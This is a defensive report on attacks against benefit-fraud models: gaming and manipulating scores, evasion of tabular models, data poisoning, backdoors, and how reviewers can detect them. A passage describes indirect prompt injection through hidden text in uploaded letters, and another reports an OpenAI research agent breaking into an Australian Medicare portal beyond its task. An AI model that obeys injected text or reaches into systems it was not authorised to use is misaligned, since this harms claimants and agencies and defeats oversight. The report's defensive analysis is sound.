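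After the correction, claimants with original scores between 8% and 20% have to alter their claims to get the treatment they would have received before. Those who do not know how to do this, or will not do it, get investigated. The calculation also assumes that everyone can alter a claim equally easily. If some people find it much easier than others, a skilled claimant who started at 35% may pass while an unskilled one who started at 15% does not, and no single threshold can fix this.

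Finding the best rule is hard in general. Hardt and colleagues gave efficient methods that come close to the optimum when the costs have a mathematical form they call separable. They proved that without such restrictions the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the hardness result to local optima, which are rules that no small adjustment would improve. No method can always find even one of these efficiently unless two classes of problem that most computer scientists believe to be different turn out to be the same. These are worst-case results, and an agency with a dozen fields and one threshold can often just try the alternatives.

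The original game has a bigger limitation for benefit systems. It measures success against the Contestant's starting attributes, so it treats every change as a distortion and doesn't distinguish the claimant who really reduced her care from the one who lied about savings. In other settings a change may be welcome, as when an exam leads students to study. The original game also has no audits, but later work, including *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), adds the risk of one. That risk should deter lies about savings more than it deters a telephone call, because an auditor who checks the call will find that it took place.

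### Colombia's poverty score

A large real example comes from Colombia, where from 1994 municipalities interviewed households for a register called SISBEN. A published formula turned answers about housing, utilities, education and household members into a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) showed that after local officials received the formula, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at that cutoff.

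A 2010 draft of their article covers about 18 million people in urban areas. The government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet some time after July 1997. From 1998, many more families scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over time. National household surveys, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, showed no such gap, which suggests the timing was not a coincidence. The gap was also larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, which fits the idea that politicians lowered scores in return for votes.

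To see how people had done it, Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most of them matched, so in most places people had changed the answers rather than the final score. The two economists then searched for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical, and marked the places with the highest proportions of them. They identified about 415,000 people, 97% of whom scored below the cutoff, compared with about half of the population in a national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with some 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, yet all had a score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data-entry clerk.

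That pattern fits officials finding a combination of answers that passed and reusing it, not thousands of families each guessing what to say, though there were stories of families hiding assets or borrowing children. In the terms used above, these were false statements, made by people inside the system and optimised against a known threshold. SISBEN at that time used a fixed formula rather than a learned model, but the formula was a weighted sum like the one in the logistic example, so the same search works on both. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) puts the manipulation at the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget, citing Camacho and Conover.

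Claimants also misreport on their own, on a smaller scale. Björkegren and colleagues cite an experiment in Indonesia in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. Colombia's planning department has since added a prediction of "income-generating capacity" to its algorithm and set up an exchange with 34 public and private databases to check what people report, according to the Colombian digital-rights group Karisma. Such checks shrink the set *A*(*x*) of claims that will pass, as long as the people who enter the data cannot also alter the records used for checking.

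### The Kenya experiment

The evidence of manipulation in Colombia had to come from traces in old data, but Björkegren and colleagues set out to cause manipulation themselves. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how the owners used their phones, but not the content of calls or messages. The researchers wanted to copy digital lenders that use such data to decide on loans. They could not make loans themselves, so they paid participants according to what a model predicted about them.

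For the first weeks, participants received no reward for changing their behaviour, which gave the researchers a baseline. The researchers then offered randomly chosen rewards for single actions, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for every text sent, to measure how easily people could change each one. Texts were much easier to manipulate than calls. For each extra US cent of reward per action, participants sent about 24.5 more texts a week but called only 0.5 more people during working hours. Some people also found manipulation easier than others did. By the 2020 estimate, it was 2.5 times easier for somebody near the top of the range than for somebody near the bottom.

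The researchers used these costs to train a rule they called strategy-robust. In their model, a person shifts each behaviour by the rule's weight on it divided by the cost of changing it. The standard rule for income took 0.395 cents off the payment for every outgoing text, and the estimated cost was 0.035, so the model predicts about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust method accounts for this reaction during training. It cut the weight on outgoing texts to 0.107, which lowers the predicted fall to about three texts a week, and barely changed the weight on outgoing calls.

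In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some saw the exact rule and had a calculator to try out different behaviour, while others knew only the goal. Across all the goals, the typical error of the standard rules rose 23%, from $4.00 when the rules were secret to $4.93 when participants could see them. The error of the robust rules rose from $3.80 to $4.31.

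The 2020 paper reports an 8% loss in performance from disclosing a robust rule, but this compares the disclosed robust rule with a standard rule kept secret. Compared with its own performance when secret, the robust rule did about 13% worse. The 2025 version of the study reports a fall of 9.3% for robust rules, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, and 23% for standard rules. On any of these figures, the robust rules withstood disclosure better. They were also almost as accurate when nobody was trying to manipulate them, with an error on the baseline data of $3.75, against $3.70 for standard rules.

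Weak evidence suggests that secrecy helped too. Participants who were told to act like a high earner without seeing the rule made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, although the rule rewarded more calls and fewer texts. Those who saw the rule changed their behavior in the direction it rewarded. But the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish any of these changes reliably from zero.

The invented agency could apply the same idea to the fields in the table. If it cut the weight on applying by telephone from 0.6 to 0.2, the attacker's two easy changes would lower the risk only to 25%, and the claim would still go to an investigator. The Kenyan results support the principle more than any particular number, because the stakes were a few dollars a week, the researchers had invited everybody to play, and phone use predicted income only weakly. The experiment also measured gaming, since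 participants changed their actual behavior. None of them made false statements or had an illegal claim to hide.

### How far tabular models give way

Field studies show what people do, but not how badly a model can fail against someone who systematically searches for the best change. Simonetto and colleagues built TabularBench to measure this for neural networks trained on tables. The first part of their attack follows the model's gradient, which shows how to alter each field to increase the error, and keeps moving the altered case back towards values that obey the rules linking the fields. The second part is a genetic algorithm that creates many altered versions of a case, then keeps and recombines the best ones to find versions that fool the model, differ little from the original and break no rule.

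The dataset most like a benefit system's, out of their five, contains 1.2 million loan applications, with 28 features and nine rules that relate those features. The table shows the percentage of cases that each of five kinds of network classified correctly, before and during the attack.

| Network | Standard training, no attack | Standard training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
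|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With standard training, the five networks were within about three percentage points of each other in accuracy when nobody attacked them, and STG came last. Under attack, STG kept most of its accuracy, while the other four got almost everything wrong. An agency that compared the five on ordinary accuracy would have had no reason to prefer STG.

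Adversarial training, in which developers add attacked cases with the correct labels to the training data, almost completely protected two of the networks. It barely helped VIME, and it made STG and TabNet unusable even for ordinary applications. Reviewers therefore learn little from a supplier's statement that a model has had adversarial training until somebody measures the result.

The data mattered as much as the type of network. On a malware dataset with 24,222 features, the attack lowered accuracy by no more than two points, even without a defence. The dataset has only seven rules, but each involves most of the features, so an attacker can hardly change one feature without affecting the rest. This suggests that an agency can get protection from the constraints between its data fields, such as the one linking the monthly amount to hours and rates, as well as from the model.

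For networks with standard training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between resistance to unrestricted attacks and resistance to attacks that kept the fields consistent. A model that did well against unrestricted attacks, which are easier to test, could therefore still do badly in the test that resembles real claims.

Newer kinds of model can also be misled. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, against evasion and found poor robustness in both. It called the overall picture bleak before turning to possible defences.

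The benchmark's figures are best read as what an attacker with access to the model itself might achieve, such as an employee or somebody who has stolen a copy. They do not show that a claimant could reduce a benefit model to zero accuracy. The gradient method requires access to the model's internals, and the genetic algorithm has to try a great many versions of an input, while a claimant gets one answer per claim. The benchmark also limits the size of a change by mathematical distance, so it treats a small change in income and an equally small change in the age of a credit line as equal, however hard each would be for a real applicant to make. It covers neural networks, although many organisations still prefer methods such as XGBoost for tabular data.

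### Letters that contain instructions

A document reader removes much of the protection that a form provides. Suppose the invented agency lets claimants upload a letter from their care provider. A language model extracts the weekly hours and the monthly amount, and writes a short note for the caseworker. The software joins the agency's written instruction for this task and the text of the letter into one sequence, and the model produces its answer from the whole sequence.

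Nothing in that sequence reliably separates the agency's instruction from the claimant's text. In prompt injection, the claimant adds wording to the letter that the model treats as an instruction. NIST calls this case indirect prompt injection because the wording arrives in material the model reads, not in a message from the user. The wording might lead the model to report a different number of hours, leave a warning out of the note, or mark the letter as checked. The claimant can put it in tiny or white print, or in a hidden layer of the file, so that a caseworker who opens the letter sees an ordinary page.

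The damage depends on what the agency allows the model to do. If software compares the extracted hours with the provider's own invoice, a false number causes a mismatch and probably a query. If the agency accepts the number as proof, the claimant can in effect set a value that the form would have checked. A model that can update case records or approve payments by itself could do harm before any official can notice.

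Whether a given instruction works depends on the model, the agency's own wording and where the text appears, so a success rate for one system does not carry over to another. NIST warns that defences against attacks on AI are mostly empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work, without proof that they do. A filter that stopped last year's wording may not stop new wording.

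### Altered documents and synthetic faces

Forging a document is different from creating an adversarial input. If a claimant edits a payslip to show a lower wage, the model reads the false wage correctly, and a person would be deceived too. An adversarial change alters pixels so that the program reads a different figure, while the payslip looks the same to a person. A caseworker who compares the page with the extracted number can easily catch the adversarial change but may miss the forgery entirely. To detect forgery, the agency needs a source that the claimant does not control, such as the employer's own report.

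Identity checks have a similar division. A face-matching program turns each of two pictures into a list of numbers, calculates how similar the lists are, and accepts that the pictures show the same person if the similarity reaches a threshold. An attacker can therefore search for a picture that scores above the threshold, much as the claimant searched for a score below 20%. NIST mentions well-known cases in which altered inputs caused models to misidentify people wearing glasses in high-security settings.

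Another method is to blend two people's faces into one photograph. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.80 and photographs of the two people score only 0.30 against each other. A careful blend might score 0.83 against each person. If an official issues an identity document with the blended photograph, both people can use it to pass the check, and each comparison looks normal on its own.

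An attacker can also get around the comparison with a synthetic face. The attacker generates a face that belongs to nobody, puts it on a forged document, and feeds matching video into the check in place of the phone's camera feed. The face matcher correctly reports a match because both images show the same face. Catching the deception takes a different check: a second program that detects whether a live person is in front of the camera, an examination of whether the document is genuine, or a search for an official record that the person exists.

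## Which attacks are realistic against benefit systems

Someone who wants benefit money can attack the model, but they can also forge a payslip, steal an identity or bribe an official. Most laboratory attacks are designed as if beating the model were the only option. A threat model is a description of who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can change, and it has to include those alternatives. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that it should also include the attacker's costs, because a real attacker takes the cheaper route to the goal.

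Which route is cheaper depends on how many claims the attacker files. To use invented figures, suppose that a false claim is worth £1,000 and that forged papers alone get it through half the time. Working out how to keep the model's score low costs £5,000 and raises the success rate to 80%. This adds £300 to the expected return on each claim, so the work pays for itself after 17 claims. A ring that files thousands of claims might therefore find it worthwhile, but a single claimant would not.

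### Who might attack, and what else they could do

The table applies this reasoning to the invented agency. Its entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Actor | Motive | Knowledge of the model | What they can change | Tries and feedback | Cheaper alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claimant | Money for one household | Rumours | Their own answers and documents | One or two claims; learns whether an investigator calls | A false statement or forged letter |
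| Organised ring | Income from many claims | Patterns in past results | Answers, documents, identities, the mix of claims | Hundreds or thousands; sees payments, refusals and delays | Stolen identities and forged papers |
| Landlord, employer or care provider | Inflated bills, fewer checks | Patterns across many clients | Rents, wages or hours on many claims | A steady flow; hears which clients face questions | False invoices |
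| Caseworker or other insider | Bribes, favours, resentment | Procedures, perhaps features and scores | Case outcomes, which become labels | Every case they handle; sees the result | Approving the false claim |
| Software supplier or its staff | Bribes, sabotage | Complete | The model, its code and updates | Unlimited private tests | Stealing claimants' data |
| Foreign state | Disruption, intelligence | Little, unless it breaks in | Whatever its intruders can reach | Many attempts; feedback depends on access | Taking the website offline |

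Landlords, employers and care providers can falsify the records that the agency uses to check claims, which claimants cannot do. A dishonest employer, for example, can supply both a false wage and the record that confirms it. But the employer's name is on every such claim, so if the agency discovers one fraud, it may find the others.

A software company that rigged a benefit model would usually lose far more if caught than it could gain. The greater danger is a single employee, or an intruder who uses the company's updates to reach its customers.

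A foreign state is the actor most likely to want the model to work badly for everyone, since fraudsters need the agency to keep paying. Digital Watch lists degraded performance among the eight attacker goals in the National Cyber Security Centre's framework. FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a think-tank submission to NIST, warns that Russia, China and Iran already use some attacks on language models. However, its example of a Chinese backdoor, BRICKSTORM, gave hidden access to ordinary business infrastructure and did not involve triggers in a learned model. Poisoning a benefit model would also be a slow way to cause disruption, and the foreign state might never find out whether it had worked.

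### What real attackers have done

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, and found no attackers who had used a model's gradient to mislead it. They then examined data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 its detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, which experts had to sort by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

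The phishing data contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. The detector could confidently misclassify a well-made adversarial page, and the experts would then never see it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that some real attackers may compute gradients, though no one can yet prove it.

Surveys of people who build machine-learning systems also suggest that attacks on models are uncommon. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had got round their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on a model. Two of the five reported poisoning and three reported adversarial inputs. Two of the adversarial-input reports were about self-driving vehicles, and those respondents doubted that anyone had acted on purpose.

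The most common reason respondents gave for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not reach their training data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues later surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), and 71.6% reported that third parties had no access to their training data. A benefit agency might give the same answer because claimants cannot open its table of past claims, but they can add rows to it if the agency retrains its model on new claims.

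The 2023 survey also shows that researchers assume attackers have more access than real systems tend to give them. Most of the poisoning papers it considered let the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, which would be 10,000 to 30,000 records at the invented agency. About a third of respondents (34.6%) ran systems open to black-box evasion, and only 4.1% ran systems that also let outsiders see the model itself.

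In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) collected 32 AI security incidents and traced many to neglect of standard security and privacy practice. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE, and noted that academics had carried out some of them without malice.

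In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) report that attackers still prefer phishing, stolen passwords and supply-chain compromise, and that attacks optimised against a particular model are not in large-scale use. Their judgement is recent and informed, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese, Grosse and their colleagues, so it does not independently confirm that work.

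Organised benefit fraud follows the same pattern. Between October 2016 and May 2021, a gang filed thousands of false claims for Universal Credit, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Members of Britain's biggest benefit fraud gang convicted*. The gang used real people and hijacked identities, and backed the claims with fictitious tenancy agreements, counterfeit payslips and forged letters from landlords, employers and doctors. When officials rejected a claim, the gang tried again until one succeeded. LBC's *Bulgarian gang behind Britain's biggest £54 million benefit fraud jailed* adds that the gang sold help through three "benefit factories" in London and gave claimants tips on fooling the system.

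The gang's success shows that a ring can file thousands of claims, learn from the results and pass its methods on. It isn't evidence of how well DWP's advances model resists fraud, because the gang stopped a year before DWP began using the model.

A search of incident research, practitioner surveys and official fraud findings found no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a benefit model. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because an agency that suffered such an attack might notice only that its model had become worse at finding one kind of fraud. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations and found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect and respond to attacks on their models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still describes a lack of clear ways to detect attacks on a model's integrity or trace who was responsible.

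### A ranking by plausibility

The list below ranks attacks on a benefit model from most to least likely, regardless of how much damage they could do. It leaves out forged papers and stolen identities, which would rank above everything on it, because they deceive the agency without exploiting how a model learns or scores.

1. Trial and error with real claims, by a ring or by claimants who share advice. This takes no technical skill, and fraudsters already resubmit claims that fail.
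2. Prompt injection in uploaded documents. One person can write the text and others can copy it, but the attack only exists where a language model reads the documents.
3. False outcomes recorded by insiders. Officials have the access and sometimes a motive, although most corrupt officials want a payment to go through and don't care what the model learns.
4. Deliberate poisoning through selected claims, like the ring's 400 truthful ones. The ring has to pay for this long before it gains anything, and it has to guess how the agency retrains.
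5. A backdoor planted by a supplier or by someone who has broken into its systems. Few people are in a position to do this, but one success could affect every agency that buys the model.
6. Inputs optimised by computer against the model. The attacker needs a copy or a good substitute, and simpler changes may work just as well.

The largest gap is between the third and fourth attacks. The first three could happen as a by-product of ordinary fraud or corruption, while the rest require someone to target the model itself.

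### Four hard cases

A refusal alone gives a fraud ring little of the information it would need for a black-box attack on the model. The official may have spotted the forged payslip, the identity may already have been in use, or the model may have flagged the claim. If the ring changes three things before trying again, it will not know which change mattered.

A payment is more informative, because the ring learns that this version of the claim works, whatever the reason, and can reuse it. Speed is also informative, because DWP's automatic approvals usually come sooner than approvals by staff. Because of the control group, some requests with low scores are delayed too, so a delay is ambiguous, but the ring can still infer from an immediate payment that its request passed every automatic check. It can use that information without knowing that a model exists.

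Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest to fool phishing detectors, and its results suggest that experience can replace technique. The winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Fewer attempts did not mean less time, since the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last. Trial and error therefore remains at the top of the list of realistic attacks. If the agency also trains on claims that it paid without checking, each successful fraudulent claim enters the data as legitimate, and the fraud ring unintentionally weakens the next model.

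An insider who mislabels outcomes is harder to rank because the motive can vary. One respondent in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues said staff at a partner company felt threatened by automation and either stalled the labelling of training data or sabotaged it. This was poisoning, because they meant to harm the model. A bribed investigator who closes 21 cases as regular only wants those cases to pass, but the false labels could hide a care provider with 100 past claims as effectively as a deliberate attack. Insiders rank third because this accidental damage requires only ordinary corruption; deliberate sabotage alone would rank lower. An agency that dismisses a corrupt official should therefore also recheck the labels on that official's old cases.

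A backdoor planted in a bought model would be much more useful to a fraud ring than trial and error, because the same trigger would work on every claim. The opportunity is common enough, since 48.1% of respondents in the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues took models from third parties and trained them further. However, the employee who plants the backdoor would have to sell the trigger to criminals, and any buyer could reveal it. The buyers would also still need identities, bank accounts and plausible papers for every claim.

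The nearest recorded supply-chain incident involved malicious add-ons rather than a backdoor in a model. The security company Koi found 824 of them among about 10,700 add-ons on ClawHub, a marketplace for AI agents, according to FDD. They contained code that gave their creators access to whatever the agent could reach. The case is a good reason to check suppliers, because it shows that criminals will put harmful components where AI developers get them. It offers little reason to think that anyone is selling triggers for benefit models, so the supplier backdoor stays in fifth place.

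Claimants who copy a prompt injection from one another need no knowledge of the model. FDD points out that an attacker does not need access to government systems either, since a document or an email is enough. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) reports that one security company, Zenity Labs, misled Microsoft's Copilot assistant with one crafted document, and that another, Noma Security, used one shared document to make Google's Gemini search leak private files. Both were demonstrations that did not involve a benefit agency.

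If a fraud ring put hidden wording into the template letters it sells, its customers might upload an attack without knowing it. The agency would find the same text in the files of ring members and of people who had only paid for help with a form, so the text could not prove intent. But because the wording is copied, an agency that finds one such letter can search for the others. Prompt injection ranks second where the software acts on what the language model extracts, and lower where officials check every extracted figure against the original document.

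### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website, although nobody had told it to attack anything. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which also runs the welfare programme Centrelink.

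The agent got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had viewed patient records, taken login details, deleted data or kept a way back in. The deputy prime minister said the portal held aggregated statistics and no individual patient records, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

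OpenAI told the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and its email went unread for about a day and a half. The prime minister said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agency, which also pays benefits, had left a public server open to an outsider's commands and learned of the breach only because OpenAI, the company responsible, reported it.

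The breach does not show that anyone altered training data. None of the published accounts describes a machine-learning model trained on the portal's files, and the prime minister said there was no sign of a wider compromise of the network. The test file shows that the agent could write to the server, which is more serious than being able to read from it, but not that it could change a table of labelled claims on another machine. To establish poisoning, investigators would have to find changed records and a model trained on them. Much of what the public knows about the breach comes from OpenAI's own review.

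If automated intrusion became cheaper, the ranking would still change in one respect. Someone who stole a copy of the model could test millions of versions of a claim without filing any of them. Computer-optimised inputs are impractical now because attackers get too few tries, so the theft would move them from last place to fourth, above poisoning through selected claims. An intruder could also flip labels directly instead of filing 400 truthful claims.

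The top three places would stay the same, because intrusion makes simpler crimes easier too. A criminal who can change the agency's records could redirect payments to another bank account today, while a flipped label has no effect until the agency retrains its model. The Medicare breach also shows a weakness in any table of actors and motives, since the agent was only looking for an answer to a question, not trying to defraud anyone.

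### How the design of the system changes the risk

Claimants cannot poison a model by filing claims if the agency trains it only once, on old cases it has checked. Retraining on new outcomes makes this attack possible, and retraining more often makes it faster. A fraud ring may have to wait 12 months for its truthful claims to affect a model that is updated yearly, but only a few weeks if the model is updated monthly. Random checks limit what the ring can then gain from false claims. If the agency investigates 5% of all claims at random, it has an 87% chance of examining at least one of 40 false claims from the ring.

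When a scoring rule is published, attackers can calculate which answers will produce the score they want instead of using trial and error, as officials in Colombia did with the SISBEN formula. Keeping the rule secret slows outsiders down but does little against staff who already know it, and it makes it harder for honest claimants to notice that the agency has scored them on a wrong fact. Secrecy also has little effect on prompt injection, because a claimant can copy the injected text without knowing how the model works.

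Instant online decisions let attackers test claims faster. Suppose a fraud ring can fill in each of five fields in two ways, which gives 32 versions of a claim. The ring can test them all in a day if the website answers at once, but testing them one after another takes more than a year if each decision takes two weeks. The ring could file all 32 together, but it would need 32 identities at the same time, and the agency might notice that the claims are similar.

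Delay also hurts honest people who are waiting for money to pay the rent. An agency could instead pay promptly and choose claims for review at unpredictable times afterwards. A quick payment would then no longer prove that a claim had passed, but the agency would have to recover money from the fraudsters it caught. Facebook hides how its spam filter works in a similar way. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the filter has several layers of checks, only some of which use machine learning, and its result is delayed. A spammer has to get past every layer and cannot easily tell which one blocked a message.

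Human review gives limited protection against evasion, because a successful adversarial input keeps a claim from reaching investigators. Review helps more when officials also check claims that the model passed, or read the original letter instead of relying on a language model's summary. But if the agency retrains the model on officials' decisions, each additional reviewer is another person who could add a false outcome to the training data.

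## How a review looks for poisoned training data

A reviewer of the invented agency's training data can start by checking the history of each row, which is easy if the agency kept good records, and then run tests that involve retraining the model. No single test covers every kind of poisoning, because a flipped label, a backdoor and 400 truthful claims leave different traces, and the truthful claims leave hardly any.

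### Where the rows came from and who could change them

*AI Data Security* (2025) recommends keeping provenance records in a database that staff can add to but never overwrite. The US National Security Agency wrote this guidance with two other US agencies and the cyber security centres of Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The guidance uses cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single label produces a different code. A signature ties that code to one person's secret key, so it shows who approved this version of the data. Under the guidance, whoever revises the data signs the revision, and engineers verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they stop the training and audit the whole database.

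These records must exist before the attack. If someone altered the table in March and the agency first signed it in April, the signature covers the altered version. Complete records expose an intruder or engineer who flips labels in a stored table. They also preserve the false row that an insider adds just before a relative's claim and deletes after the decision. But they don't expose a bribed investigator who closes a case as regular, because he makes a genuine entry under his own name and every hash still matches.

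The reviewer therefore also needs a list of everyone who can write to the data, including claimants, care providers, investigators and engineers. With a log of who entered each finding, the reviewer can look for unusual patterns in one person's entries. Suppose one investigator handled 21 of a care provider's 100 cases and found them all regular, while colleagues found 19 of the other 79 irregular. If the cases were assigned at random, an honest investigator would find all 21 regular about 0.3% of the time. That justifies a second look but not an accusation, because 1,000 such comparisons would produce about three results like this by chance. The comparison would miss an investigator who passes only some of the irregular cases, or one who uses a colleague's login.

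The guidance also distinguishes attacks from ordinary drift by speed, treating slow changes as more likely to be drift and abrupt ones as more likely to be an attack. In a benefit system, the speed of a change is weak evidence. A ring could file its 400 truthful claims at a steady eight a week, and the provider's score would drop suddenly when the agency retrained the model at the end of the year. A new benefit rule can also change claims abruptly without any attack.

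### Re-checking a sample of labels

To catch false findings, the agency can ask a second investigator to decide a random sample of past claims again, without seeing the first result. If a share *q* of the rows is poisoned, the probability that a sample of *n* rows contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With 400 poisoned rows in 100,000, *q* is 0.004. A sample of 100 rows has a 33% chance of including at least one poisoned row, and the agency needs to sample about 750 rows for a 95% chance.

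That assumes the second investigator recognises every poisoned row. If they recognise only 80%, the sample has to grow to about 935. An investigator who only rereads the file, with the forged invoice or the bribed colleague's notes still in it, will recognise far fewer. A useful re-check needs evidence from outside the file, such as a call to ask the client how many hours of care they received.

Reviewers need much larger samples to detect targeted attacks because these alter so few rows. An investigator who flips 21 labels has poisoned 0.021% of the table, and the agency would have to re-check about 13,300 claims for a 95% chance of finding one. If the reviewer already suspects the care provider, checking 12 of its 100 claims gives the same chance. But if the agency's records fell into 1,000 groups of that size, checking 12 claims in each would take 12,000 re-checks, so checking by group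 saves little unless the reviewer knows which group to suspect.

A wrong label does not establish an attack. If honest mistakes affect 2% of labels, a sample of 750 rows will contain about 15 such mistakes, along with perhaps three poisoned rows. The reviewer therefore has to check whether the errors cluster around one provider, investigator or month.

Re-checking labels would not detect the ring's truthful claims. A sample of 750 would include about three of them, and the second investigator would agree with the first that all three are regular. The sampling formula gives the chance of drawing a poisoned row, but drawing one helps only if something on that row is wrong. Information about the claims as a group, such as hundreds of applications sent from the same few devices, is more likely to expose the ring.

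### Unusual rows and influential rows

Outlier analysis looks for rows that differ from most of the others, and needs only the data or a simple model trained on it. It works well on careless attacks and on accidents such as a misplaced decimal point. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five automatic outlier filters against attackers who expected them. The filters measured, for example, how far a row lay from the average of its class or from its nearest neighbours, or how badly a model fitted it. Each filter deleted the most unusual 5% of each class before training.

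The older attacks they tried all failed against these filters. They then designed new attacks that put poisoned rows close together, so that each had near neighbours, and that searched only among rows the filters would accept. With 3% poisoned data, a spam detector's error rate rose from 3% to 24%, and a film-review classifier's rose from 12% to 29%. Results varied a lot between datasets, and one of the new attacks hardly affected a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s.

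The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, which a claimant would not know. But the attacker was trying to reduce the model's overall accuracy, while a fraud ring needs to change the results for only one group. Koh and colleagues also note that a row that passes every filter may still look odd to a human expert.

For that reason, an agency would do better to use outlier scores to choose claims for people to read than to delete rows automatically. Deleting 5% of each class would remove 250 of the hypothetical agency's 5,000 irregular claims and 4,750 regular ones. Many of those regular claims would be from honest people in unusual circumstances, and the next model would have less evidence about people like them.

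In influence analysis, engineers look for the training rows that produced a suspicious result. They remove some rows, retrain the model or estimate the effect of retraining, and measure how far the result moves. They need the data, the training program and a suspicious result to start from. Removing rows one at a time would miss the ring, because removing one of its 400 truthful claims raises the provider's recorded rate only from 8.00% to 8.02%, while removing all 400 returns it to 40%. The reviewer should therefore remove rows in batches, by provider, investigator or month of filing. Even then, the test shows only which rows the low score depends on, not whether they were poisoned, since a provider that really had reformed would produce the same jump.

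### A second model trained on trusted claims

The agency can also build a small set of claims that it has good reason to trust, for example 5,000 drawn at random and each decided by two investigators working separately. Engineers train a second model on this set and compare its scores with the main model's. If the scores differ widely for a group, the reviewer can look there for poisoning. *SAGE* (2026) proposes using verified examples more directly, to clean poisoned data based on its similarity to them.

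This comparison can reveal broad damage, but a random set of 5,000 claims would include only about five from the care provider. If 40% of the provider's claims were irregular, there would be an 8% chance that all five were regular. If 8% were irregular, that chance would be 66%. Five claims are therefore too few to tell these rates apart. Fifty would probably be enough, since the reviewer would expect about 20 irregular claims at the higher rate and four at the lower.

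The trusted claims also have to be recent. If the agency collects them while the ring is still filing honest claims, the trusted claims will confirm the provider's low score. To notice when the ring starts cheating, the agency has to keep adding randomly chosen new claims, including ones the model passed. An old trusted set can also cause false alarms, since it may disagree with the main model only because claimants' circumstances have changed.

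### Searching for a backdoor

Standard accuracy tests rarely reveal a backdoor. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), triggers planted in image classifiers worked between 97% and 100% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary pictures of clothing fell by no more than 3.3 percentage points.

A method called spectral signatures searches the training data for poisoned rows. A neural network turns each row into a list of internal values before it produces a result. For each label, the method takes all the rows with that label and finds the direction in which their internal values vary most. It then flags the rows farthest out in that direction, because rows that share a trigger often end up there. The reviewer needs the data, the trained model and a rough idea of how many rows are poisoned.

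How well a detection method works depends heavily on the attack. *RPP* (2026) compares several methods on ten kinds of backdoor. Spectral signatures found 93% of the poisoned samples in the simplest attack, but only 12% in the Narcissus attack, where the poisoned samples are correctly labeled. Another method, ASSET, found 92% in the Narcissus attack but only 53% in a different one. A reviewer who does not know which attack to expect therefore cannot pick the right method.

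False alarms are also a problem when poisoned rows are rare. The spectral signatures method wrongly flagged 5.6% of clean samples in its best result. With the same performance at the invented agency, it would flag 372 of the 400 poisoned rows and about 5,600 clean ones, so only one flagged row in 16 would be poisoned. Some published detection rates come from tests with much heavier poisoning. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) reports finding more than 97% of the poisoned images in a set of traffic signs, but these made up 5% to 15% of the data, equivalent to 5,000 to 15,000 of the agency's claims.

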